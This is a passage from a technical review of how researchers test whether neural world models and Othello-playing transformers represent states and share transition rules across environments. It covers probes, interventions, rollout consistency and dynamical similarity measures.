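The model may also encode the state non-linearly. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* passed the true state of a simulated cart-pole through an invertible non-linear function. Linear probes then did poorly, but non-linear probes still recovered the state perfectly. A non-linear probe is therefore worth trying when a linear one fails, though it needs a control task more than a linear probe does.

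### PokeWorld: readable, recoverable and used

Both probes may fail for a simpler reason, which is that the observations do not reveal the quantity. Tan and colleagues designed PokeWorld, the simulation behind their drag results, to check for this. A robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object's mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k change from episode to episode, but its appearance never does. Its velocity v follows

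m · dv/dt = f − γmv + w,

where f is the force from the finger and w the force from the walls. The size of f is k·d^1.5, where d is how far the finger and object overlap.

Each hidden parameter has a different observable effect. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a push changes the velocity. Stiffness determines the height and length of the spike in contact force, but barely affects the motion.

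Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate each parameter directly from 16 steps of observations. Each network's R² on new episodes is the recovery reference for that parameter. They then trained world models with different inputs and prediction targets, though every model also predicted its own future latent states. They froze these models and fitted linear probes. All the scores below come from stretches that include contact, and "finger data" means the finger's position and velocity.

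| Inputs | Additional prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger data | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch, finger data | Touch, finger data | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference from images, touch and finger data | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The stiffness probe failed on the second model, which received touch but did not have to predict it, even though the model's observations allow an R² of 0.78. The researchers explain that encoding a parameter reduces the training error only if the parameter changes the expected value of something the model predicts, and stiffness affects little besides the touch signal. When they removed the moments of contact from the touch target in one training run, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.00.

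A recovery reference can also be too low. The probe scored 0.43 for stiffness on a world model that received only images and learned to predict touch, so images appear to reveal something about stiffness. But the recurrent network scored −0.03 using images alone. It had received the object's trajectory, extracted from the images, but not the finger's, which probably hid the details of each contact. A high reference proves that the information is available, but a poor estimator can produce a low one even when the information is there.

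To measure whether forecasts use a parameter, Tan and colleagues compared two slopes:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the parameter) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the parameter).

They estimated both slopes by regression, holding the starting state and the other parameters constant. S is 1 if the forecast changes with the parameter at the same rate as the real outcome, and 0 if the forecast doesn't change with it. For example, a puck launched at speed 1 coasts 10 units on table A and 3.3 on table B, which has more friction. If a model forecasts 8 and 5, S is 0.45. If it forecasts 5 and 8, S is −0.45, because the model predicts that the puck coasts farther with more friction.

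The slope ratio quantifies the earlier finding that probe scores and forecasts can disagree in either direction. The model whose glide forecasts responded correctly to drag, despite a weak probe score, is in the table's fourth row, with an S of 1.04. The model that forecast longer glides at higher drag, even though a probe read drag from it almost perfectly, had extra training targets that depend linearly on each parameter, including the change in the logarithm of a gliding object's speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ.

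Tan and colleagues compared this model with a baseline that had the same inputs and architecture but lacked the extra targets. They used a separate test for each parameter. For mass and stiffness, S measures how the parameter changes the effect of a push. For drag, it measures how far the object travels after the finger lets go.

| Parameter | Probe R², baseline | Probe R², extra targets | S, baseline | S, extra targets |
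|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Drag | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read, but the forecasts changed far less. For mass, the error in the predicted effect of a push even rose slightly. To find out why, the researchers froze both models and trained new forecasting layers on them. On the model with extra targets, layers trained to predict future latent states had an error of 0.34, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 means predicting no effect. Supplying the true parameters barely helped. Layers trained to predict the effect of the push had an error of 0.19, so the original objective had been the main obstacle.

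On the baseline, layers trained on the effect of the push also had an error of 0.19, but their S for mass was 0.06, compared with 0.60 on the model with extra targets. Two models can therefore predict a push equally well on average even though mass influences one model's forecasts ten times as much as the other's. These models are small and received the object's position and velocity directly, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems, though the distinction between reading and using a parameter probably does. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports four world models for PushT with nearly identical probe scores for the state, 0.89 or 0.90, but task success rates from 49.3% to 92.7%.

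A slope ratio (S) near 1 still does not prove that a network has learned a shared rule. Suppose a network stores separate rules for frictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and always applies the nearest. Over frictions spread evenly across that range, S for its forecasts of the next speed is 1.125. A plot of the forecasts against friction would reveal three steps, which the regression does not show.

Deleting a readable direction can be just as ambiguous. Mehta and Baviskar erased the directions that encoded mass from the raw pixels of their videos. In the simple scene, this lowered R² for the slide distance by only 0.001, because the box's position in every frame supplied the same information. With a varied camera and clutter, it lowered R² by 0.350. If an intervention changes the forecasts in one environment but not in another, redundancy may be the reason.

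### Results, remaining explanations and next tests

| Result | Explanations that remain | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A state probe transfers, but also works on an untrained network | Similar inputs, with shared or separate dynamics | Make the environments look different while keeping the same states |
| A state probe transfers between environments that look different, with varied launches, and fails on an untrained network | A common state format, with one rule or several | Change the speed in the latent state and compare the forecasts in each environment |
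| The transferred probe has a high correlation but a low R² | A shift or a change of scale, or a correlated quantity such as position | Vary the launches, then fit a scale and shift on some episodes and test them on others |
| The transferred probe fails, but the matched probe works | A rotated or curved format, or unrelated formats, with one rule or several | Fit a rotation at some speeds and test it at others, then try a non-linear probe |
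| The matched probe fails, but the recovery reference is high | A non-linear format, or training that gave the model no reason to keep the quantity | Try a non-linear probe and measure whether the forecasts depend on the quantity |
| The matched probe fails and the recovery reference is low | Uninformative observations, or a weak estimator | Train a better estimator, or record longer and more varied episodes |
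| A friction probe works at friction values left out of its fit | One rule with friction as a parameter, or stored rules in order of friction | Plot the forecasts against friction in small steps, including values outside the training range |
| The slope ratio is near 1 | A shared rule, or several stored rules close together | Compare the predicted transitions at frictions between and beyond the training values |

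## Interventions across rule sets: transformers trained on several versions of Othello

A board game makes it easier to edit a network's latent state and compare its forecasts across environments, because the rules determine exactly what the network should forecast after the edit. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

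### A board inside a move predictor

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, with one token for each square, and was given neither the board nor the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%), so the network had not simply memorised games.

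The researchers could also read the board from the network's latent states. Their best non-linear probe misread only 1.7% of the squares, while linear probes misread more than 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes failed because of their labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not its colour. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were more than 99% accurate. A black-or-white probe fitted only to black's turns would get the colour of every disc wrong on white's turns, so poorly chosen labels can make one shared format look like two.

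To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues changed the contents of one square by adding the matching probe direction to the latent state. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors (illegal moves plus missed legal ones), compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had similar success with another editing method, even on boards that no legal game can produce.

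The puck's rule takes the current speed and returns the next one, but a transformer cannot update its board this way, move by move. As Nanda and colleagues explain, it would need as many layers as a game has moves. A game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It reconstructs the board from the whole list of moves at every turn, so any update rule it has learned is implicit in that reconstruction.

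### Four games

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on more than one set of rules. They define a game by its starting board, a validity rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the board after a move. They used four games:

- Classic is standard Othello.
- NoMidFlip has the same starting board and validity rule, but a move flips only the disc at each end of a trapped line. The two games produce identical boards until a move traps three or more discs in a line.
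- DelFlank changes all three parts. The starting discs are spread out, a player may move next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs leave the board.
- Iago has the rules of Classic but scrambles which token stands for which square.

The networks were the same size as Othello-GPT, with eight layers and a latent state of 512 numbers. The single-game networks trained on 20 million random sequences. The two-game networks trained on 40 million, half from each game, with no labels showing which game a sequence came from. The researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0 is uniform guessing and 1 is a perfect match with the correct probabilities. Every network scored above 0.98, and adding a second game lowered scores by about half a percent.

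### Probe directions and the best rotation

Chawla and colleagues fitted separate linear probes for each game to the latent states of a network trained on two games. Each game's probes have 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each square. They measured the cosine similarity between matching directions, such as those for "C3 is mine" in Classic and in NoMidFlip.

They also measured similarity after Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one set of directions as close as possible to another. If cᵢ and vᵢ are matching directions in the two games, it chooses the matrix R that minimises

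Σ ‖R·cᵢ − vᵢ‖²

where R may rotate or reflect the whole set but must leave all lengths and angles unchanged.

| Game compared with Classic | Similarity before alignment | Similarity after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Higher by 0.05 at most |
| DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline | 0.03 | 0.68 |

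The baseline is as high as 0.68 because a rotation in 512 dimensions is very flexible. If the 192 directions in each set were all perpendicular to one another, some rotation would match the two sets perfectly, whatever the directions stood for. The match can be imperfect only if the angles between directions in one set differ from those in the other. The aligned score therefore tests whether, for example, the angle between "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" is the same in both games. A score of 0.98 is strong evidence that such angles match, while 0.90 is weaker evidence than it first appears.

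The similarity before alignment is better evidence about reuse, because the next layer's weights respond to fixed directions. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so most weights that respond to a disc in Classic will also respond to it in NoMidFlip. A cosine of 0.67 corresponds to 48°, the same angle as in the puck example, where the probe still transferred well.

### Editing one game's board with the other game's probe

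Chawla and colleagues then repeated the earlier editing experiment in the two-game networks. They flipped or erased a disc using the probe from either the game in progress or the other game. In both the Classic–NoMidFlip and Classic–DelFlank networks, the other game's probe worked almost as well.

The strength of the pushes could explain why they succeeded with DelFlank despite the 48° angle. A push at 48° to the correct direction moves the state 67% as far along that direction as a correctly aimed push of the same strength, so making it one and a half times as strong makes up the difference. The researchers did not fully optimise the strength of their pushes, and they note that pushing at all eight layers may overdo the edit. Much of a misdirected push goes into other directions, where it could have corrupted other squares, but the low error counts show that it mostly did not. The two games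 evidently use overlapping directions, but the experiment cannot show that the directions are interchangeable.

Li and colleagues point out that after an edit at a single layer, later layers still draw on unedited information from earlier in the network, which is a good reason to edit several layers. But editing every layer makes it harder to see where in the network the two games use the same board representation. It also replaces part of the computation between layers, where an update rule would have to be.

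The edit tests the validity rule more directly than the update rule. The researcher changes a disc and checks which moves the network then predicts are legal, but doesn't check what the next move would do to the edited board. Classic and NoMidFlip have the same validity rule, so the same weights could compute legal moves for both. DelFlank has a different one, so the result there shows that a similar board representation can be used for two validity rules. Neither result shows how the network computes which discs to flip or remove.

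### Scrambled tokens

The evidence from Iago includes an intervention as well as the angles between probes. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to pairs of latent states from the same games written in Classic and Iago tokens, pooling all layers and positions. They then gave the network new Classic sequences, rotated its latent states at one layer, and compared its predictions with the corresponding Iago moves. Without the rotation, the network scored −2.9, far worse than guessing. With the rotation at any one of the first seven layers, its score was nearly perfect. With the rotation at the eighth layer, the score started high but fell as the game went on. The researchers explain that no layers remain to process the rotated state, and that the shared rotation probably fits late layers less well.

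This result is better evidence than a high aligned similarity because the rotation was fitted on some sequences and tested on others. The network can do the first half of its computation on a Classic sequence and the second half as though the sequence were in Iago, so the computations for Classic and Iago must pass through closely matching stages.

Matching stages can still use different weights. The Classic and Iago directions for the same square are almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.03, so a neuron that detects a disc in Classic will miss it in Iago unless its weights cover both directions. A network that stored two separate copies of the same game would also pass the rotation test. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned the structure, but not whether it learned it once or twice.

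### Sequences that are legal in both games

Many sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For instance, when a move traps three discs, the middle one changes colour only in Classic. The best forecast uses the recognition formula from Wang and colleagues, treating the two games as the stored environments and giving each legal move within a game equal probability. Because the players choose at random, even a move that both games allow provides some evidence of which game is being played. If Classic allowed 8 moves at that turn and NoMidFlip allowed 10, the move favours Classic by 10 to 8.

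On such sequences, NoMidFlip probes still decode some of the squares whose states differ between the games, so the network keeps at least partial information about both boards. The probes are most accurate at layer 5 and become less accurate as the game goes on. The Classic and NoMidFlip directions differ most for the squares whose states conflict most often. Conflict frequency explains 35% of the variation in this difference at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network uses extra capacity only where the games' board states are likely to differ.

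Part of this pattern could come from the probes. Each sequence produces one latent state, so if the two games require different labels for it, the two probes must point in different directions. This does not readily explain the sharp rise after layer 5, which suggests that the network itself separates the games there.

Other experiments also place the choice of game around layer 5. Through layer 4, a probe for the probability of each game did no better than one that received only the list of moves. From layer 5 on, it was about 90% accurate. The researchers then measured how strongly the latent state favoured the correct game after each component:

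1. Layers 1 to 3 carry a weak signal.
2. The feedforward part of layer 4, which processes each position in the sequence separately, amplifies the signal about fivefold. Its output is concentrated on the squares where the two games disagree.
3. Attention in layer 5, which moves information between positions, produces the largest single increase. One of its eight attention heads does most of this: switching it off lowered the signal by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head.
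4. The feedforward part of layer 5 also contributes to the signal.

To test this circuit, the researchers pushed its components towards one game or the other on new ambiguous sequences. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, Classic's share of the probability was 0.48 without a push, 0.68 after a push towards Classic and 0.01 after a push towards NoMidFlip. Pushing the next most important head had no effect. When they switched the circuit off, the total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, so average accuracy would barely change even though the model had lost the component that tells the games apart. But moves legal only in the wrong game became over a hundred times more likely, rising from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

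A simpler intervention at layer 5 shifted activations along the direction that separates the two games. This changed the predicted moves but barely changed the outputs of the NoMidFlip probes, even on conflicting squares. This suggests that the network computes information about both boards and then selects which to use. It could use a single computation of legal moves for both boards, since the two games have the same validity rule.

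The Classic–DelFlank network behaves differently, probably because shared sequences are rare in its training data. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 are still legal in Classic after five moves, 19 after ten, and fewer than one after twelve. On longer shared sequences, DelFlank probes at layer 5 were only 67% accurate, while Classic probes were 99% accurate. Intervening at layer 5 to steer predictions towards DelFlank had essentially no effect, but intervening at layer 2 shifted them strongly towards DelFlank and raised the accuracy of the layer 5 DelFlank probes to 77%. The network's computation seems to favour Classic from early on, with information about the DelFlank board decaying afterwards.

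### Shared state and shared updates

The *MetaOthello* experiments are strong evidence that a network can represent the boards of two games in a similar format and use that format for its predictions, but much weaker evidence that it uses the same dynamics for both. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state rather than a model that predicts the next one. A network with a shared board representation and a circuit that selects the rules is similar to the hypothetical puck network that keeps one speed axis and two lookup tables.

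The signal in layer 4 fits two accounts of the update rule. The network may reconstruct one board and correct the middle discs when the game is NoMidFlip, in which case the two games share most of the update. Or it may reconstruct both boards separately and compare them. Either would produce a signal concentrated on the squares where the two boards differ.

Switching off neurons could help decide between these possibilities. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*) used decision trees to describe when each neuron responds in a network trained only on standard Othello. Short rules about the board predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with an R² above 0.7. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move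 to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. In a two-game network, one could switch off neurons that compute disc flips in Classic and test whether the network tracks the NoMidFlip board less accurately where the two update rules agree.

Many of the neurons detect particular patterns on particular squares, so even a network trained on one game may hold hundreds of local rules rather than a single rule. If so, sharing dynamics would mean reusing many of those local rules in the second game.

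Accurate board probes do not guarantee that a network has learned the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, although both led to the same board. The paper looks at changes between states instead. In an Othello-GPT trained on random games, the distance between consecutive latent states gave some indication of whether a move was illegal, ranking a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is a modest result from one game, and the paper makes no causal claim.

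Othello's discrete board makes transfer easier. Each square has only three possible contents, so a probe or an edit only has to land on the correct side of a boundary. A change of scale can leave every square correctly classified, just as it can leave the puck's left/right accuracy unchanged.

The rules are also discrete, and nothing in the four games corresponds to friction. The networks could do well by recognising which of two games they were in, and the study did not test them on a third set of rules. However, Classic and NoMidFlip could belong to a family of games in which a move flips up to n discs from each end of a trapped line. NoMidFlip has n = 1, and Classic has n = 3 because a line on this board can trap at most six discs. The game with n = 2 would be the counterpart of a table with γ = 0.2, and a larger board would allow more values of n.

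The study's scale also limits how far its results generalise. The researchers used one small architecture, trained each network once, and mixed two games at a time in equal amounts. A network trained on fifty games, some of them rare, might share more across them because it lacks the capacity to store each one separately. It might also commit to common games early, as the Classic–DelFlank network did on its rare shared sequences.

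### Alignment without shared tokens

In an earlier study, *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) kept the rules fixed and changed only the tokens. They wrote the same game in several artificial "languages", each with its own token for every move. They then trained a non-linear probe on latent states from one language and used it to read the board from another. When the two languages had no tokens in common, the probe's accuracy was 0.53, little better than calling every square empty. With one shared token it was 0.82, and with two it was 0.97, about as accurate as a probe trained and tested on the same language. These are averages over three training runs.

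The result for separate tokens does not contradict the Iago experiment, where similarity was also close to zero before alignment. Hua and colleagues did not fit a rotation, so their unaligned networks may also have represented the board in the same way along different axes. Shared tokens make a network more likely to use the same axes, but they are not always necessary. With 20 languages and no shared tokens, some groups of languages still aligned. Some probes returned an almost perfect board with the colours reversed, which the researchers counted as a match.

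Their intervention experiment is a useful contrast to *MetaOthello* because it shows that the other language's probe can fail. In an unaligned network, editing the board with that probe left an average of 2.75 errors, no better than the 2.68 without an edit, while the matched probe left 0.28. In an aligned network, the two probes left 0.20 and 0.19 errors. A strong edit to the latent state is therefore not enough by itself to explain why one game's probe works in the *MetaOthello* networks.

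Hua and colleagues also found that representing the board the same way in two languages does not ensure that learning in one carries over to the other. They first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, then trained them further on varied games in one language. Predictions in the other language did not improve, even when the board representations were aligned. They did improve when the two languages shared a set of output tokens from the start. The obstacle may therefore have been converting the board into moves. Even so, the result shows that two environments can share a state while part of the computation that uses it remains separate.

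### Similar codes in separately trained models

Two networks that share no weights can represent their environments in similar ways. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two kinds of world model that learn the video games Breakout and Pong from images. IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*) converts each image into tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*) generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Both systems train a new model for each game.

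Linear probes read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of up to 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. For the ball's position in Pong, the scores were 0.97 and 0.98. Probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network scored below −1 for the ball in Breakout. In both games, position was about equally readable from every transformer layer of IRIS and most readable from the narrow middle of DIAMOND.

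Zhang attributes these common patterns to the architectures. The patterns cannot be evidence of shared dynamics within a network, because Breakout and Pong each have their own model. Zhang also used each probe only within its own game, so the study does not show whether the two models use compatible directions.

Zhang's interventions, reported only for Breakout, are less informative than those in Othello. Larger pushes along a probe's direction in IRIS changed the predictions more (with a correlation of at least 0.96), but a large enough push in almost any direction could do that. Zhang did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the position that the edit implied, whereas the Othello experiments compared every edited prediction with the legal moves.

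## Comparing the learned transitions themselves

Evidence about shared dynamics has to come from the transitions, because state probes and edits to an Othello board don't test the rule that turns one state into the next. Even the puck network with two stored lists passes every state probe.

### Faithful latent dynamics

A basic requirement is that the learned transitions are right. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Rodrigo Gonzalez Laiz and Steffen Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let zₜ be the latent state that the encoder computes from the observations and actions so far, aₜ the next action and f̂ the learned dynamics model. Their condition on the dynamics is

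f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

where zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of what really happens next. Encoding after a true step must give the same result as predicting from the encoded state. Suppose the encoder stores the puck's speed as 2v. On table A, a puck at speed 1 has the latent state 2. After one real step its speed is 0.9, which the encoder stores as 1.8, so the dynamics model must turn 2 into 1.8.

An encoder that returned 0 for every input would also pass, because the dynamics model would only have to predict 0. The other condition rules this out by allowing two situations to have the same latent state only if they are physically the same. With several tables, friction has to count as part of the physical state, since a puck at speed 1 slows to 0.9 on one table and to 0.7 on another.

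To measure violations of the condition on the dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC):

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H).

The model encodes the start of an episode, then uses the recorded actions to predict the latent state H steps ahead, ẑ_H, without any further observations. The encoder computes the actual latent state, z_H, from the real observations. The score is the R² between ẑ_H and z_H across episodes, calculated for each entry of the latent state, with more weight on entries that vary more. A faithful model scores 1 at every H. Because each model has its own latent space, the predictions were also decoded into physical quantities and scored on those. The two scores ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

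A simulation with no learned network shows why probes cannot replace this measure. A planner controls a cart-pole using the true simulator as its world model, and the researchers add increasing noise to the simulator's transitions. As the noise grows, LRC and reward both fall. Linear and non-linear decoding stay at R² = 1 throughout, because they are computed from the true physical states, which the noise does not affect.

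In an experiment with exact transitions and noise added to the encoder, LRC collapsed while decoding stayed accurate, and the reward could stay high too. A low LRC therefore does not prove that the transition rule is wrong, because the model may start from a slightly wrong state and the rollout then magnifies the error.

### Consistency in trained models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three families of world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWorldModel learns only to predict its own next latent state. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up the pole of a cart-pole, and reaching a target with Reacher, a two-jointed arm. For each task, they trained one version of every model on the true physical state and another on images, then tested each version on 1,000 episodes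 of random actions.

Given the physical state of the cart-pole, all three families had an LRC of at least 0.95 at ten steps. Given images, LeWorldModel scored 0.97, DreamerV3 0.64 and TD-MPC2 0.30. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards from images. To find out how, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its latent dynamics alone. The version trained on physical states earned about 900 of 1,000 points in the two swing-up tasks. The image-trained version earned at most about 550 with the pendulum and 400 with the cart-pole, so the removed parts had been compensating for poor dynamics.

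Some of the difference arises because a single image does not show velocity. Training TD-MPC2 with the true velocities alongside the images raised its LRC at ten steps from 0.30 to 0.81. According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That claim is too strong for LeWorldModel trained on the cart-pole's physical state, which had an LRC of 0.999 at 30 steps and a reward of 757.

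They also tested a released TD-MPC2 model, a single network with 317 million parameters trained on many environments. It controls 11 kinds of simulated body in 30 tasks, and its encoder and dynamics model receive a learned vector of 96 numbers that identifies the task. Across the tasks, reward and LRC at 30 steps were uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.11, p = 0.56). In several tasks, including most of those with a walking body, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to 0. The model received physical states rather than images, so image input cannot explain the low LRC. High reward in many environments is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the dynamics of any of them.

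LRC measures accuracy within each environment. A model needs this accuracy to have captured the dynamics its environments share, because it could otherwise be applying the same wrong rule in all of them. But accuracy does not show that the model uses the same rule across environments, since the puck network with two lists would score 1 on both tables.

The 30-task model would allow a simple test of sharing. Tasks with the same body should have the same physics and differ mainly in their rewards. If the model uses one set of dynamics for that body, replacing one walking task's vector with another's should not change the predicted motion. The encoder also receives the vector, so this result would also require the two tasks to share a state format. The study does not report such a test.

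### Motifs that recur across tasks

Neuroscientists have compared learned dynamics across tasks in recurrent networks, which update an internal state from its previous value and the current input. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained each network on 15 tasks like those psychologists give to people and animals. In one, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. An extra input identifies the current task. These networks produce responses and do not predict an environment, but the same question arises of whether they reuse dynamics across tasks.

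The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states the network would stay in if its input never changed. The puck's speed rule has one, at v = 0. A network that has to remember a direction can use a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. When the pattern of movement around a set of fixed points carries out a particular computation, Driscoll and colleagues call it a dynamical motif.

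To test whether two tasks use the same motif, they blended the inputs that identify the tasks,

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂,

and followed the fixed points as α rose from 0 to 1. If the points moved smoothly, the researchers counted the motif as shared. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring. Two categorisation tasks shared a fixed point that pushes the state away from the boundary between the categories. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so lack of space was not the cause.

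The researchers also switched off groups of units. Without the group most active during delayed responses, performance dropped only in tasks that include a delayed response.

A smooth path does not prove that the network shares dynamics, because separate circuits can also produce one. Suppose two circuits with no weights in common compute 0.9v and 0.7v, and the network adds their outputs in the proportions s and 1 − s. As s goes from 0 to 1, the multiplier rises smoothly from 0.7 to 0.9 and the fixed point stays at 0. Switching off units helps to detect this case, because losing one circuit would ruin the predictions on one table only. A jump is not conclusive either, because some other path between the two inputs might have been smooth, as Driscoll and colleagues point out. Their method can therefore support a claim of sharing but cannot rule sharing out.

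### How a disturbance spreads

Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, returned to the same family of tasks with a different measure. Suppose something nudges the network's state at time s. If the matrix Jₜ describes how a small change at time t carries over to the next step, the effect of the nudge at a later time t is

P(t, s) = Jₜ₋₁ Jₜ₋₂ ⋯ Jₛ.

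The Green's operator is the collection of these matrices for every pair of times. It records where a disturbance enters the computation and where its effects appear.

Hazelden's toy example compares two systems that differ in one connection. With numbers chosen for illustration, both follow

x′ = 0.9x + cy, y′ = 0.7y,

with c = 0.5 in one system and c = 0 in the other. Both have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.7, which set how fast disturbances die away. If y starts at 0 it stays there, and x shrinks by a tenth at each step in both systems. Their trajectories are identical. Now raise y by 1. In the first system, x ends up higher than it would have been by 0.5 after one step, 0.8 after two and 0.965 after three. In the other, x does not change at all. Equal trajectories and equal eigenvalues can therefore hide different internal routes.

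The same thing can happen in tests of a world model. Let x be the puck's speed and y the tilt of the table, and suppose every test episode uses a level table. Both systems would then have a perfect LRC, even though tilt affects speed in only one. Test episodes therefore have to vary everything the transition rule might depend on.

For the 15 tasks, Hazelden used the Green's operator to describe how disturbances spread in each part of each task, then scored the similarity of every pair. The method is judged by the probability that a pair known to share a motif ranks above a pair that does not, where 0.5 is chance. The Green's operator reached 0.920, compared with 0.852 for patterns of activity and 0.941 for a measure like Driscoll and colleagues' own, based on which units vary in which part of a task. Shuffling the motif labels while preserving the timing of the task periods still gave 0.812,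 so timing alone accounts for much of the result.

The operator is more useful for details that summaries of activity can miss. In the two categorisation tasks, disturbances could grow or shrink by nearly the same amounts while moving the state in substantially different directions. Driscoll and colleagues had found shared fixed points for these tasks, so two tasks can share a motif when compared by their fixed points and still differ when compared by their operators.

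### Dynamical similarity analysis

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares two systems without looking for fixed points. It describes each system by a matrix that predicts its next measurements from a stretch of recent ones. If the two matrices are F and G, the distance between the systems is

min ‖G − QFQ⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

The distance is 0 if the matrices differ only in the orientation of their axes. Older measures such as Procrustes analysis and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the shapes of trajectories but not how the state moves along them. The puck's speeds on tables A and B both trace a straight line towards 0, so they differ only in how quickly the puck slows.

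In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested the three measures on recurrent networks whose similarity they could predict. The main task combined several simpler ones, and the reference networks learned it directly. Other networks first trained on some or all of the simpler tasks. Earlier work by Driscoll and colleagues implied that networks trained on all the simpler tasks should resemble the reference networks most, those trained on only some of them less, and untrained networks least. With 72 networks in each group, only DSA produced this order.

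DSA did not detect finer differences. Networks trained on one part and networks trained on two were about equally far from the reference. DSA distance explained only 12% of the variation in how much two networks differed in accuracy. In Mamba, a newer kind of sequence model, the internal dynamics of most trained networks resembled those of untrained ones. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba learned these simple tasks mainly in its output layers, in which case there would be few learned dynamics to share.

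A small DSA distance need not mean that two systems follow the same rule, and a large one need not mean that they differ. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, make this criticism and propose conjugacy as the proper standard. Two transition rules f and g are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling h of the states satisfies

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)).

For two transitions to match, stepping and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling and then stepping. DSA can miss such a match because it allows only rotations and reflections. In the toy system with c = 0.5, recording y in units half as large changes the connection to 0.25. The system is the same, but no rotation turns one matrix into the other. Godara and colleagues also found that DSA failed to recognise simple systems that they had relabelled with a known smooth function. Their own method recognised them, but it had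 an advantage because its search included the correct function.

Conjugacy is too loose a test of shared dynamics, though. On table A, the speed shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. If every speed v is relabelled as v^3.385, the relabelled speeds shrink by a factor of 0.7, as on table B, because 0.9^3.385 is 0.7. Any two tables with friction factors between 0 and 1 are conjugate in this way, whether a network handles them with one law or two stored rules. If only linear relabellings count, tables A and B never match, even in a network that applies one law to both. A measure of similarity between the dynamics on A and B therefore cannot show on its own whether the network learned a shared law, because under such a law the transitions should differ by exactly as much as the friction requires.

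### Transplanting a transition

A more active test is to take a transition from one setting and apply it in another. In *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a video model inspired by two connected brain areas, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, and trained it on videos of people handling objects. One part compares successive latent states and compresses the change into a short vector, the latent transition. Another combines a latent transition with the current latent state to predict the next frame.

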